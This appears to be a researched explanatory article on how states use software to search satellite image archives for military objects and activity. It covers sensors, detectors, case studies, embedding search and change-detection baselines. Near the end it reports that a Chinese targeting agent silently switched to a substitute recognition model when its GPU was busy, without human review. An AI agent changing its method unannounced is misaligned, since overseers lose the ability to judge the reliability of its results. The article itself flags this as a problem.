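# Machine Analysis of Satellite Image Archives and What States Can Watch

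## What can states see from orbit, and why did so much of it go unexamined?

Satellite imagery analysis uses pictures taken from orbit to find out what is on the ground and what has changed there. Governments use it to count tanks and aircraft, watch missile bases, check that other states keep to arms treaties, warn of attacks and pick targets. In the United States, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) flies the government's spy satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses the pictures, including those it buys from companies. For most of the field's history a person had to examine each picture, and satellites now take far more pictures than people can examine. The unexamined pictures are stored in archives that cover many places over many dates. Since about 2017, armed forces and intelligence agencies have used software to mark military objects in these images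 and compare the same place across time.

### Sunlight and radio pulses

An optical image records sunlight that the ground reflects. In its guide to its capabilities, NGA distinguishes panchromatic sensors, which produce something close to a detailed black-and-white photograph, from multispectral sensors, which record several bands of the spectrum and can produce colour images. Optical images are the easiest kind for a person to read, but optical sensors can't capture the ground in darkness or through cloud.

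A radar satellite sends radio pulses at the ground and records the echoes, which a computer turns into a picture. Because the satellite supplies its own illumination and uses radio waves, it works at night and in almost any weather. A radio beam spreads in proportion to its wavelength divided by the length of the antenna, which limits the sharpness of the image. A 10-metre antenna sending 3-centimetre waves from 500 kilometres up lights a patch of ground about 1.5 kilometres wide. Synthetic aperture radar produces a much sharper image by recording echoes from the same spot at many points along the satellite's path and combining them as if one enormous antenna had received them all. Commercial radar satellites achieve resolutions well under a metre this way.

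Radar images take practice to read. They have no colour, and a grainy speckle covers everything. Metal edges and corners reflect the radar pulse back to the satellite and look bright, while a smooth runway or still water reflects it away and looks black. A parked tank appears as a small cluster of bright points, which an untrained reader might not recognise.

### What one pixel covers

Ground resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers, largely determines what analysts can learn from an image. At the same resolution, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers far fewer pixels than a warship 150 metres long.

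| Ground resolution | Tank | Length of warship | Questions an analyst can hope to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | about 23 by 12 pixels | 500 pixels | Is it a tank or a truck? How many are there? Often, what type? |
| 50 cm | 14 by 7 pixels | 300 pixels | Is it a tank or a truck? How many are there? |
| 3 m | about 2 by 1 pixels | 50 pixels | Has the vehicle park filled up or emptied? Is a large ship at the pier? |
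| 10 m | less than one pixel | 15 pixels | Has someone built a runway or cleared a site? Is the harbour busy? |

At 10-metre resolution, a tank covers about a quarter of a pixel and only tints it. At 3 metres, it is a smudge that could equally be a truck or a shipping container. But forty tanks lined up on gravel change the look of the whole vehicle park, which may be enough for someone watching a known garrison.

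Advertised resolutions slightly overstate the detail in satellite images. Planet, an American company with hundreds of small satellites in orbit, sells its widest-coverage images with 3-metre pixels, but the European Space Agency (ESA) puts the resolution of the satellites that currently take them at 3.7 metres when they look straight down. Planet resamples the data to a finer grid, which adds pixels but no detail.

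Even 30-centimetre imagery has limits. Pierson (2026) notes in *Sensing the Threat* that general analysis often requires knowing only that an object is a tank or a truck, whereas choosing it as a target can require telling a Russian T-72 from a T-90. The two tanks have hulls of nearly the same size and differ in their turret fittings, some of them only a pixel or two across.

Sharp pictures need big telescopes. The smallest detail a telescope can separate is about 1.22 times the wavelength of the light, times the distance, divided by the width of the mirror. From 500 kilometres, in green light, seeing 3-metre detail takes a mirror about 10 centimetres wide, and seeing 30-centimetre detail takes one about a metre wide. That is why Planet's satellites with 3-metre resolution could be smaller than a carry-on suitcase, as Robert Cardillo, then director of NGA, described them in a 2017 speech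 to satellite builders (NGA, *Small Satellites Big Data*). The Pelican satellites that Planet is preparing to build in Berlin, which have 30-centimetre resolution, are in the 300-kilogram class (Planet, 2026).

Sharper images also tend to cover less ground, because a satellite can store and transmit only so much data. One frame from Planet's 3-metre fleet covers about 32.5 by 19.6 kilometres, according to ESA, which works out to about 70 million pixels. At 30 centimetres, the same area would take 7 billion. Operators have therefore mostly chosen between imaging large areas coarsely and small areas in detail.

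### How often a satellite comes back

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes while the planet turns beneath it. It is above any one site for a few minutes, and then it may not have a good view of that site again for days. A satellite can hover over one spot only from about 36,000 kilometres up, where a one-metre mirror could not resolve details smaller than about 22 metres. A state therefore gets a series of images of a site taken on different dates, and analysts have to infer what happened in between.

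The revisit rate, or how often a satellite or constellation can image the same place, depends mostly on the number of satellites. Planet advertises daily images of all the Earth's land. NASA, which buys the company's data for research, calls the coverage "near-daily", a safer description if only because clouds block the view on many passes. Customers who need more detail can order 50-centimetre images of a chosen place several times a day.

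One kind of fleet covers everything at 3 metres, and the other takes sharp pictures of places somebody has asked about. The gap between them is closing. Planet's *Our Constellations* lists an upcoming fleet, Owl, that is meant to provide 1-metre-class images nearly every day. At that resolution a tank covers about 7 by 3.5 pixels, which is enough to count vehicles in the open but probably not to identify them. If the fleet works as planned, there will be fairly good pictures even of places nobody had suspected.

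### Who takes the pictures, and how many

Government fleets used to consist of a few very capable satellites. The NRO has been adding a "proliferated" network of many smaller ones, and many of the more than 200 satellites it has launched in the past few years are for this network. NRO (2026) reported that the network made more than 400,000 collections in 2025. The agency does not give the exact number of spacecraft in it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. The fleet is still growing, and another batch went up on 5 December 2026 (Dinner, 2026, *SpaceX launches classified spy satellites from California for US National Reconnaissance Office*).

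Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, took about 800,000 images in the twelve years from 1960. The new network made half that many collections in one year. The comparison is loose, since a "collection" may not be the same unit as a frame of Corona film. It also leaves out the NRO's older, larger satellites.

Commercial operators work on a larger scale still. Planet says it can collect up to 300 million square kilometres of imagery a day, about twice the Earth's land area, though ESA gives 200 million for the same fleet. Both figures are maximums, and the area photographed on a given day may be smaller. Planet's archive holds more than 10 billion square kilometres of imagery, enough to cover all the land on Earth more than sixty times. NGA's unclassified store of images for software developers holds 1.4 million pictures from suppliers that include the optical operator BlackSky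 and three radar operators, Capella, ICEYE and Umbra.

NGA's deputy director, Markham (2026), told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* that a single NGA web service had delivered more than 325 million unclassified images to users in 2025. That figure counts deliveries to a user base of more than 400,000 people, so if a hundred of them open the same picture, that presumably counts as a hundred deliveries. The figure is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how many pictures satellites took or how many of those an analyst studied.

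### What an analyst does with one image

An analyst who opens an image of an airfield first checks where, when and from what angle the satellite took it. The analyst then searches the runways, aprons and shelters, identifies objects by their shape, size, shadow and surroundings, and counts them. Comparing the image with earlier ones can show whether a third bomber is new or whether the fuel trucks were there last month. Finally, the analyst writes a report, because an image without one is of little use to a commander.

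Cardillo began his career as an analyst at a light table, and he said he spent those years hunting for, counting and identifying individual objects on blurry photographs. In the same speech, he said that tracing the coastline of a river delta on the border of India and Bangladesh would have taken one analyst five hours. A program called Beachfront did it in under six minutes.

Patient study of photographs has sometimes mattered a great deal. In October 1962 interpreters at the National Photographic Interpretation Center, the CIA-run office that did this work during the Cold War, found Soviet missiles in Cuba on photographs from a U-2 aircraft. But pictures were scarce in those years, and more cameras, or faster ones, would have let states learn more. Only 12 of the first 30 Corona satellite missions succeeded. The satellite dropped its film in a canister, which an aircraft caught by its parachute.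 On the first successful mission, President Eisenhower saw the photographs six days after the catch.

Much of the imagery went unexamined because satellites collected more than analysts had time to study. Robert Cardillo, who directed the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said in a talk reported by Federal News Network that in his early days "either a human exploited it, or it didn't get exploited", and images nobody had time for went into the library. By the time of that talk, in the later 2010s, the satellite company Planet alone was taking 1.5 million pictures a day, and NGA had about 14,000 employees.

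In a June 2017 speech that Breaking Defense (2017) published, Cardillo said NGA would need eight million imagery analysts to examine by hand the commercial satellite imagery it expected over the next 20 years. He dropped the word "commercial" when he repeated the claim that summer, and the Federal News Network report gives the number as six million. Cardillo was using the number to make a point to an audience, so it isn't reliable as a staffing estimate.

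Still, a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Covering the Earth's land once takes about 234,000 of Planet's 3-metre frames, each of which fills some 35 ordinary computer screens at full size. If an analyst spends an hour on each frame, or just under two minutes a screen, examining one day's coverage would take about 29,000 analysts, roughly twice NGA's current workforce of just over 15,000. If reading time grows with the number of pixels, the same coverage would take about a million analysts at 50 centimetres and about three million at 30 centimetres.

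No agency tries to examine every image. Analysts spend their time on lists of known sites, which is manageable. Spending a quarter of an hour a day on each of a thousand airfields takes about 30 people. Covering all of the roughly 49,000 airfields on which NGA keeps navigation data would take about 1,500, a large but conceivable commitment for airfields alone. But people cannot search everywhere for things nobody yet knows about. The unexamined images were therefore probably mostly of places that nobody had a reason to check, which is also where an adversary would prefer to put something new.

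More satellites do not by themselves make a state better informed. Its surveillance capacity depends on how many places it watches, how often it watches them, how soon a result reaches someone who can use it, and how reliable that result is. Corona did well on the number of places, and its first successful mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights before it. It did badly on frequency and delay, and its reliability depended on the interpreters' eyesight and judgement. The new constellations have greatly increased how many places can be watched and how often, but a place is only watched if a person or program examines the images. Some of Planet's newest satellites shorten the delay by analysing images in orbit, before transmission. Improving one part of surveillance capacity can worsen another, and reliability is the easiest to lose, because a program that examined every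 image quickly but badly would improve the other three.

### Sixty years of trying to automate it

People have wanted machines to do this work for about as long as there have been satellites. The National Photographic Interpretation Center was already exploring computer methods during the Cold War, according to Pierson, who once ran analysis at NGA. In the 1980s and 1990s engineers built "automatic target recognition" systems, which looked for features that their designers had specified in advance, such as an object of a certain length with a certain pattern of edges. These systems could work well on images like those their designers had in mind, but failed when a low sun, snow or different terrain changed the edges. Pierson calls them brittle and thinks they left analysts with a lasting belief that only people could read a complicated scene. That belief was reasonable given the evidence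 at the time. Sensors improved and storage got cheaper in the 2000s, but agencies mostly used these gains to show many feeds side by side on screens, with a person still looking at them.

In 2017 the Pentagon tried again, starting with drones. Cardillo said that year that one sensor in a single combat theatre produced as much footage every day as three seasons of professional American football. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, to deal with this kind of drone video. It used deep learning, in which a program learns from many labelled examples which features identify a vehicle, so nobody has to write them down. The software only marked objects of interest, and analysts, who had previously watched all the footage themselves, checked the marks.

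Pierson attributes Maven's success to that narrowness and to engineers who worked alongside users and kept adjusting the models on live mission data. She advocates wider use, and she reports that in 2026 analysts still did most American imagery analysis by hand, even though the programme, now NGA Maven, produces millions of detections.

Deep learning also gave the old pictures a new use as training data. NGA had decades of imagery that its analysts had labelled, and in 2017 Cardillo was already offering to share such data with companies in exchange for algorithms. According to Breaking Defense's *‘AI gold mine’*, the agency also holds its analysts' written reports, cross-referenced to the images they describe. A program can learn from those reports what an interpreter saw in each picture, but there are no reports for the images that nobody opened.

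## How does software find military objects in a satellite image?

Most of this software works as a detector, a trained program that marks objects of given kinds in an image and gives each mark a score. Like Project Maven's software, a detector learns from labelled examples, such as pictures in which people have drawn boxes around tanks. Training adjusts the program until it draws its own boxes in the same places.

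### From labelled pictures to a list of coordinates

A detector first needs labelled images to train on. The public collection xView has 744 labelled images at 30-centimetre resolution, covering 60 kinds of object, 26 of them vehicles. In *Scalable Dynamic Origin-Destination Demand Estimation Enhanced by High-Resolution Satellite Imagery Data*, Liu, Guarda and colleagues (2025) trained a vehicle detector on xView to measure road traffic, merging the 60 kinds into broader ones. Merging gives the detector more examples of each kind but loses distinctions that an intelligence analyst might need.

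A modern detector is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations that use millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects, measures how far the network's boxes are from theirs, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on a million or so ordinary photographs, which therefore responds to edges, corners and textures, and continue its training on satellite images. They test the finished detector on labelled images kept out of training, because a network can score well on images it has in effect memorised.

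A network accepts a square a few hundred pixels wide, while a satellite scene can have tens of millions of pixels. Shrinking the scene to fit would make anything the size of a vehicle disappear, so the program cuts the scene into tiles at full resolution. The tiles overlap, so an aircraft cut off at the edge of one appears whole in the next.

Faster R-CNN, the design Liu and colleagues chose, processes each tile in two steps. First, one part of the network proposes regions that might contain an object. Then another part labels each region with an object type, gives it a score between 0 and 1, and tightens the box around it. The score may not be a reliable probability, so far fewer than 90% of marks that score 0.9 may be correct.

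The program usually draws several boxes around one aircraft, because neighbouring proposals and overlapping tiles can each produce one. To remove the duplicates, it keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next-highest remaining box. It measures overlap by dividing the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. Two boxes 20 pixels square, offset sideways by 5 pixels, share 300 of the 500 pixels they cover, an overlap of 0.6. With a typical limit of 0.5, the program deletes the one with the lower score. If the offset is 10 pixels, the overlap is 0.33 and the program keeps both.

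Finally, the program discards every box whose score falls below a threshold its operators have chosen. It converts the positions of the remaining boxes from pixels to latitude and longitude, using the location data that come with the image. The output is a list of alerts, any of which may be wrong, giving the type of object, score, location and date for each.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a detector searches 10,000 tiles, and 100 of them contain a military aircraft. These invented counts show what might happen at three thresholds.

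| Threshold | Aircraft tiles marked | Aircraft tiles missed | Empty tiles marked | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 285 | 25% | 95% | 2.9% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 96% | 50% | 0.02% |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which is 95 out of 380 at the lowest threshold. Recall is the share of real objects that the software finds, here 95 out of 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty tiles that the software wrongly marks, here 285 out of 9,900, or 2.9%. Even at this low rate, three in four alerts are wrong because empty tiles outnumber tiles with objects 99 to 1.

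Raising the threshold removes both wrong alerts and real aircraft, and the best setting depends on the job. Someone looking for a hidden missile battery will accept hundreds of wrong alerts to avoid missing it, if there are people to check them. Researchers often combine the two measures into one number, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high. In the table it is 0.40, 0.80 and 0.66, so a researcher who tuned for F1 would choose the middle row and miss a fifth of the aircraft.

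### Why overhead images are hard

A car is only a few pixels wide in a satellite image, so small changes in those pixels can affect whether software finds it. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tested ship detection on 47 scenes with more than 24,000 labelled ships, from small boats to ore carriers. The researchers degraded the images to 1-metre and 2-metre resolution and trained three detectors, light enough that they could run aboard a satellite, on each version. Going from 1 metre to 2 metres lowered average precision, a score out of 100 that averages precision over the whole range of recall, by roughly 4 to 8 points. Moderate blur or noise lowered scores less, and severe blur and noise together lowered them most. Even with the sharpest simulated optics at 1 metre, the best detector scored about 41. The researchers trained each detector only once per setting, so the small differences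 may be due to chance.

Objects seen from above can also point in any direction. In ordinary photographs, trucks have their wheels at the bottom, and a network can rely on that. Engineers rotate and mirror satellite training images so that the network is trained on each object at many angles. When jets are parked diagonally, wingtip to wingtip, upright boxes drawn around them overlap heavily, and the step that removes duplicate boxes can delete the box around a real aircraft. Some detectors therefore draw rotated boxes.

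A state may have built only a dozen of the weapons that interest an analyst most, which leaves software very few pictures to learn from. Many objects also look much like others. *OVEarth-Bench* (2026), a test for programs that search images for a named object, pairs each object with others that a program should not mistake for it. For the C-17, an American military transport, these include the smaller C-130, the Boeing 747 and the KC-135 tanker. For the F-35 fighter, they include the F-16, the F-22 and the F/A-18.

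In a radar image, a vehicle's bright points come from metal edges and corners that face the satellite, so turning the vehicle can rearrange them completely, whereas a tank that has turned keeps the same shape in an optical image. Labelled radar examples are also scarce. Before releasing *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a large collection of radar images of vehicles, its creators found fewer than 200,000 usable examples of radar targets in public collections, most of them for finding ships.

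For about three decades, the standard test for recognizing vehicles in radar images has been MSTAR, a dataset from the 1990s. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists the usual setup, which is easy because the test images closely resemble the training images. Networks train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and are tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Each vehicle type is represented by a single vehicle, so the same T-72 appears in both sets. Networks now score close to 99% on this test.

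Part of that score does not come from recognizing the vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), reports a test in which researchers blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and left only a strip of bare ground 16 pixels wide around the edge. A network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, about seven times the rate of guessing. Presumably it had learned which vehicle went with which patch of field. On the newer ATRNet-STAR images, a network given complete pictures scored only 22.8% when tested on places absent from its training. Erasing everything but the vehicle raised this to 30.8%, close to the best published result of 33.6% for images of that kind.

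### The Missouri search for missile sites

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes a University of Missouri experiment that applied the whole process to a real military target. The researchers searched about 94,000 square kilometres of land in south-east China opposite Taiwan, an area roughly the size of Portugal. These missile sites suit a detector well because a typical one has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, often with a circular road and earth banks. An open-source list gave 14 such sites in the area.

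The team trained the network on 94 sites elsewhere in China, plus four pictures of ordinary ground 5 kilometres from each. Because 94 is very few, they shifted, mirrored and rotated every picture and made black-and-white copies, turning the 94 into 893,376. The copies help a network recognise a site that is off-centre or at an odd angle, but they add no examples of layouts missing from the original 94.

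The network scored each 256-metre-wide square of ground for whether it contained a missile site, instead of drawing boxes around objects. The team cut images at 1-metre resolution into about 66,000 tiles, and the tiles into 19.7 million overlapping squares. They left out about 5,100 square kilometres where only coarser images were available. The team then kept the 9,278 squares that scored at least 99%, about one in 2,100. A second program merged neighbouring squares into 2,079 candidate places and ranked them. These covered 136 square kilometres, 0.15% of the ground the network had processed.

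Running the network took about 13 hours on four graphics processors. Preparing the training pictures and training the network had taken about 23 hours, and cutting up the images took up to eight hours for each of the area's ten parts.

To find out how much labour the software saved, the team had three students search the whole area by eye. Each student had about 700 hours of experience with other imagery work. Six other people accepted or rejected the software's candidates one at a time.

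| Who searched, and how | Average time | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students with some experience, by eye | 60 hours | 85% | 95% |
| Four novices, checking the software's candidates | 42 minutes | 86% | 95% |
| Two experienced people, checking the software's candidates | 43 minutes | 94% | 100% |

Marcum and colleagues estimated that the search was 81 times faster with the software, after allowing for the coarse images it skipped. The novices spent a little over a second on each candidate.

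All three students found two sites that were missing from the open-source list, which brought the total to 16. The software greatly reduced the work of searching, but the only new sites among its candidates were the same two. With only 16 sites, missing one lowers recall by about six percentage points, and results varied widely between people. The students each missed between one and four sites, and one novice missed five.

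All six people who relied on the software missed the same site because the software never showed it to them. The network had given the site a score of 99.999%, but only one square there had passed the threshold, and the merging program discarded isolated marks as noise.

Without the reviewers, the list would have been close to useless, because only 15 of its roughly 2,100 candidates were real sites, a precision of about 0.7%. Even a correct alert identified launch pads that did not necessarily hold a working battery. Launchers move between sites or hide in nearby buildings, and Marcum and colleagues note that one often cannot tell from a single image whether a site is active.

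### What later searches achieved

The Missouri network is now two or three generations old, and members of the same group had improved on it by 2020. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020), Cannaday, Davis and colleagues estimated that a detector with 99% accuracy on test pictures would still make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, and they worried that analysts would soon tire of checking them. A newer network cut the candidates from about 2,100 to 354, which included all 16 missile sites.

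They then trained separate detectors for the parts of a site: launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles. For each candidate, a small network used the number of parts nearby to decide whether the site was real. One version kept all 16 sites and 39 wrong candidates, a precision of 29%. Another kept 15 sites and 11 wrong candidates, a precision of 58%. At the 2017 reviewers' pace, checking the 55 candidates from the first version would take about a minute. The team picked these versions as the best of more than 200 combinations based on their results on the same 16 sites, so the results would probably be worse in a new area.

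Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data and software, built a similar pair of detectors for older Soviet-designed missile sites. One draws a box around the site and the other finds the objects inside it. The company also uses the points that analysts marked on earlier images of the same place to guide each new search.

Computing time was also no longer much of an obstacle. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a system that searched 119,000 square kilometres for fracking wells in two hours and marked 3,200. Searching the Crimean peninsula for aircraft in sharper images took 12 hours. Doubling the number of processors halves the search time, so customers can get results sooner by buying more. The system's detectors had a recall of over 90%.

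### Pretrained models and search by similarity

All these detectors need labels for each kind of object, and most pictures in the archives have none. Researchers therefore also train networks on unlabelled pictures. One method hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. Another takes two altered versions of one picture and trains the network to produce the same output for both. To do either well, the network must pick up regularities in how things look, so engineers can then adapt it to a particular job with far fewer labels. Prithvi-EO-2.0, a pretrained model for satellite images, was trained on 4.2 million samples, each with images from several dates. Researchers at AIRCAS (2025), the aerospace information institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built SARCLIP, a pretrained model that links radar images to text.

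A pretrained model also makes it possible to search images without a detector. The model turns each tile into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and tiles that look alike get similar lists. To compare two lists, a program multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when the products add up to 0. For example, (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) score 1, while (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3) score 0. *Earth Embeddings* (2026) describes the basic search, in which a program computes the embedding for one place of interest, compares it with stored embeddings for tiles around the world, and keeps the closest matches.

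*Lens* (Akbari Asanjan, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool built at Pixxel, a satellite company. The user clicks on a spot and the program returns every place that resembles it. An analyst who has found one odd-looking shelter could therefore search an archive for others like it the same afternoon. The tool uses DINOv3, a model that Meta pretrained without labels, and stores 384 numbers to describe each patch of ground 160 metres wide.

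The raw lists were unreliable because part of each one depended on where the patch lay within its tile, so a patch in a top-left corner tended to match other top-left corners. About 5% of best matches fell at the same position in the tile, 13 times as many as chance would produce. The team ran a blank image through the model to isolate the part that depends on position, then removed it from every list, which cut the figure to 0.8%. They also subtracted the average of the whole area, so that sand counts for little in a desert. This helps when the thing sought is rare but makes results worse when it covers more than about 13% of the area.

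On one thread of an ordinary Apple processor, Lens indexed 1.3 million patches in 169 seconds and searched all of them in less than half a second. Those patches cover about 34,000 square kilometres, so at that rate the same thread could index all the land on Earth in about nine days.

Searching from a single click is much less accurate than using a good detector. In a test on eight kinds of land cover, with the best threshold for each, it averaged 33% precision, 56% recall and an F1 of 0.39. F1 was 0.80 for water, 0.56 for built-up land and only 0.09 for wetlands. Raising the threshold did not necessarily help. In a Saudi desert, it cut recall for irrigated fields from 55% to 27% while precision stayed at about 45%, so higher-scoring matches were no more likely to be correct. The images had 10-metre pixels, and a tank covers less than one of those, so the results can't be applied to weapons.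 Akbari Asanjan and colleagues suggest using the tool to create training data. A person corrects its list in a few minutes, and the corrected list is used to train an ordinary detector. That could supply a first hundred labels, slightly more than the Missouri team had.

Some tools let users search by describing what they want to find in words. *Zero-Shot Satellite Image Retrieval through Joint Embeddings* (2026) presents GeoQuery, which covers the world in image tiles 5.12 kilometres wide. The images come from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites that photograph at 10-metre resolution. A model that accepts both pictures and text wrote descriptions for a subset of the tiles. GeoQuery matches the user's words to those descriptions, then searches the whole world for tiles similar to the matching ones. *EarthEmbeddingExplorer* (2026) offers search by text, picture or location using any of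 eight pretrained models. It samples one patch, 384 pixels wide, from one in every nine grid cells of about 10 by 10 kilometres. These patches cover less than 2% of the ground, so they miss most individual sites.

### Language models that describe images and run detectors

Language models that accept images can also examine a satellite image directly. In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) tested this on surface-to-air missile sites. They asked each model to describe an image in detail, and counted a site as found if the answer contained the word "military", "missile" or "silo". On 203 images of military sites, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 32%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33% and OpenAI's o1 13%. They then gave a small model with two billion weights further training on 301 images, which raised its score from 19% to 80.8%. The trained model wrongly mentioned something military in 2 of 100 civilian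 images.

The test put the general models at a disadvantage. Köksal and Alatan had chosen 188 of the 203 images because a large general model had already failed to recognise them, and the question did not indicate that military sites were of interest. When they asked that large model directly whether each picture showed a military area, it recognised 245 of 318 military images, against 101 with the open question. Companies have since replaced all these general models with much stronger ones. The civilian pictures were easy for every model because they came from in and around cities. The civilian sites that the small model mistook for military ones were industrial plants and circular fields.

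A language model can find objects by calling other programs, known as tools, including specialist detectors. In such an agent system, the model reads a request in plain words, breaks it into steps, chooses and runs a tool for each step, and uses the result to decide what to do next. *RemoteAgent* (2026) measured the benefit on DIOR, a public test of finding objects in overhead images. An agent that passed the work to specialist detectors scored more than 21 points above Falcon, a model that draws the boxes around objects itself, and came within a point of SkySense, the best specialist system in the comparison. *RemoteAgent* attributes the remaining gap to requests that the language model sent to the wrong tool. So an agent finds objects about as well as the detectors it can call, with some extra errors from choosing between them.

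*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) describes an agent with a tool for detecting military facilities, alongside tools for estimating stored carbon and assessing volcanoes. Such agents have been better suited to single images than to archives. Feng, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Earth-Agent*, criticise earlier agents for handling only ordinary colour images, and only one or a few at a time.

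In spring 2026 researchers at AIRCAS unveiled the Air Target Agent System in a journal of the Space Engineering University, which the Chinese military runs. According to The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post story, the language model splits a request to analyse a port into finding ships, classifying them, analysing the docks and predicting traffic. It runs some of these tasks at the same time and shares intermediate results between them. A patent application from the same institute by Qi, Luo and colleagues (2026) covers a similar arrangement, with some subtasks run in sequence and others in parallel.

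In the port test, the system cut analysis time from 342 seconds to 198, and the share of tasks that succeeded rose from 70% to 90%. The reported figures cover speed and reliability of operation but not precision or recall, and a task can run to completion and still produce the wrong number of ships. During one experiment, the recognition model failed because other work was occupying the graphics processors, and the system switched to a different model without anyone stepping in. An analyst would want to know about such a switch, since the substitute may make more mistakes.

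## How does software turn years of images into a warning?

A detector produces a list of objects with places and dates. A warning is a claim that activity somewhere has changed in a way that matters. To get from the list to a warning, software has to compare images of the same place, work out what is normal there, and report only changes too large to be ordinary variation. An error at any step can make it report a change that never happened.

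### Making two pictures comparable

Two satellites rarely record a site in the same way, because their pixels differ in size, they look down from different angles, and they measure slightly different bands of light. In *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues set out three groups of corrections for a US intelligence programme called SMART. The first group is geometric. A program shifts and stretches each image until a given pixel covers the same ground in all of them. If it is off by one pixel, the edge of every bright roof next to a dark road shows up as a change. Tall buildings also seem to lean away from the camera, so their roofs appear in different places in pictures taken from different angles, even when the ground lines up.

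Next the program removes the effect of haze and estimates how much light the surface itself reflects. Finally it corrects for differences between sensors, often with a linear formula: corrected value = gain × measured value + offset. Engineers calculate the gain and offset by comparing pictures that two satellites took of the same place at nearly the same time.

Change detection, the automatic comparison of images from different dates, can begin only after this. The crudest method subtracts one image from the other and marks the pixels that differ most. It also marks snow, ploughed fields and long winter shadows. Planet warns customers about snow and shadows in *How Do Earth Observation Analytics Detect Objects, Changes, and Patterns at Scale?* A newer method compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that pretrained models use to describe a tile of an image. In *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related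 Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart (2025) cut Planet's 3-metre images into tiles about 96 metres wide. Their model reduced each tile to 128 numbers, and the program measured change as the cosine distance between a tile's numbers before and after an attack.

Although the model was trained without labelled fires from Sudan, it achieved higher recall and F1 than three older methods. The team estimates that it could mark burned areas within 24 to 30 hours if the sky is clear. But the test covered five places totalling less than 19 square kilometres, all chosen because observers had already reported fires there, so it gives little idea of how many false alerts the method would produce across the whole country.

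### What normal looks like

For a site with vehicles, the usual measure is the number of vehicles. Suppose a detector finds 40, 44, 38, 42, 41, 39, 43 and 41 vehicles in eight images of a garrison car park. The average is 41. The standard deviation, which measures how far the counts typically stray from the average, is 2. A common rule raises an alert when a new count is more than three standard deviations above the average. Here that means more than 47, so a count of 52 would trigger an alert.

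These numbers depend on the detector as well as on how many vehicles are in the car park. If the detector's recall is 80%, an average count of 41 means that about 51 vehicles were there. If engineers switch to a detector with a recall of 95%, it will find 48 or 49 of the same 51 vehicles and set off the alert, although nobody has parked an extra car. Engineers can avoid this by running the new detector over the archive and recomputing the baseline before they use the detector for alerts.

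Counts also vary with the calendar, so a baseline that mixes Sundays with weekdays has a wide spread and hides real changes. Keeping separate baselines for each day of the week takes about seven times as many images.

Designers must also choose which looks to include in the baseline. Many systems use a rolling baseline built from the most recent looks, so that a site that grows for ordinary reasons stops causing alerts. Such a baseline can't detect a steady build-up. If a depot gains one vehicle between every two looks, the average of the previous eight looks is 4.5 vehicles below the newest count. But the rise also increases the standard deviation of those eight counts to about 2.4, so the newest count is only 1.8 standard deviations above average. A gain of ten vehicles per look gives the same 1.8. With any window length, a perfectly steady rise stays below 2.2 standard deviations, so a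 three-standard-deviation rule would not fire however large the depot became. Comparing with a fixed period in the past solves this, but causes repeated alerts about every site that has legitimately grown.

Software can also estimate how busy a site is without counting vehicles. Harner, Groener and Pritt (2020), of Lockheed Martin, trained programs to do this from the texture of free European radar images, which were too coarse to show individual vehicles. The satellite came back every 12 days, which limits the method to activity that lasts for weeks.

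### More looks produce more sightings

Suppose trucks are present at a depot on 20% of days in each of two years. Satellites capture ten usable images of the depot in the first year and 25 in the second, after a new constellation launches.

| | Looks | Expected sightings of trucks | Sightings per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Second year | 25 | 5 | 20% |

Sightings rise by 150% because satellites take images more often, while activity stays the same. Dividing sightings by the number of images taken removes the false increase. A similar mistake, in which analysts took more frequent imaging for more activity, helped make the case for invading Iraq in 2003.

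*WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024) lists how many free satellite images were available for the SMART test regions in each year. The number rose from 282 in 2016 to 2,011 in 2018 because a pair of European satellites had come into service. A count of images showing construction would therefore have risen about sevenfold even if the amount of construction had not changed. The team's software merges each year's images into one composite, so a year with 2,000 images carries no more weight than a year with 280.

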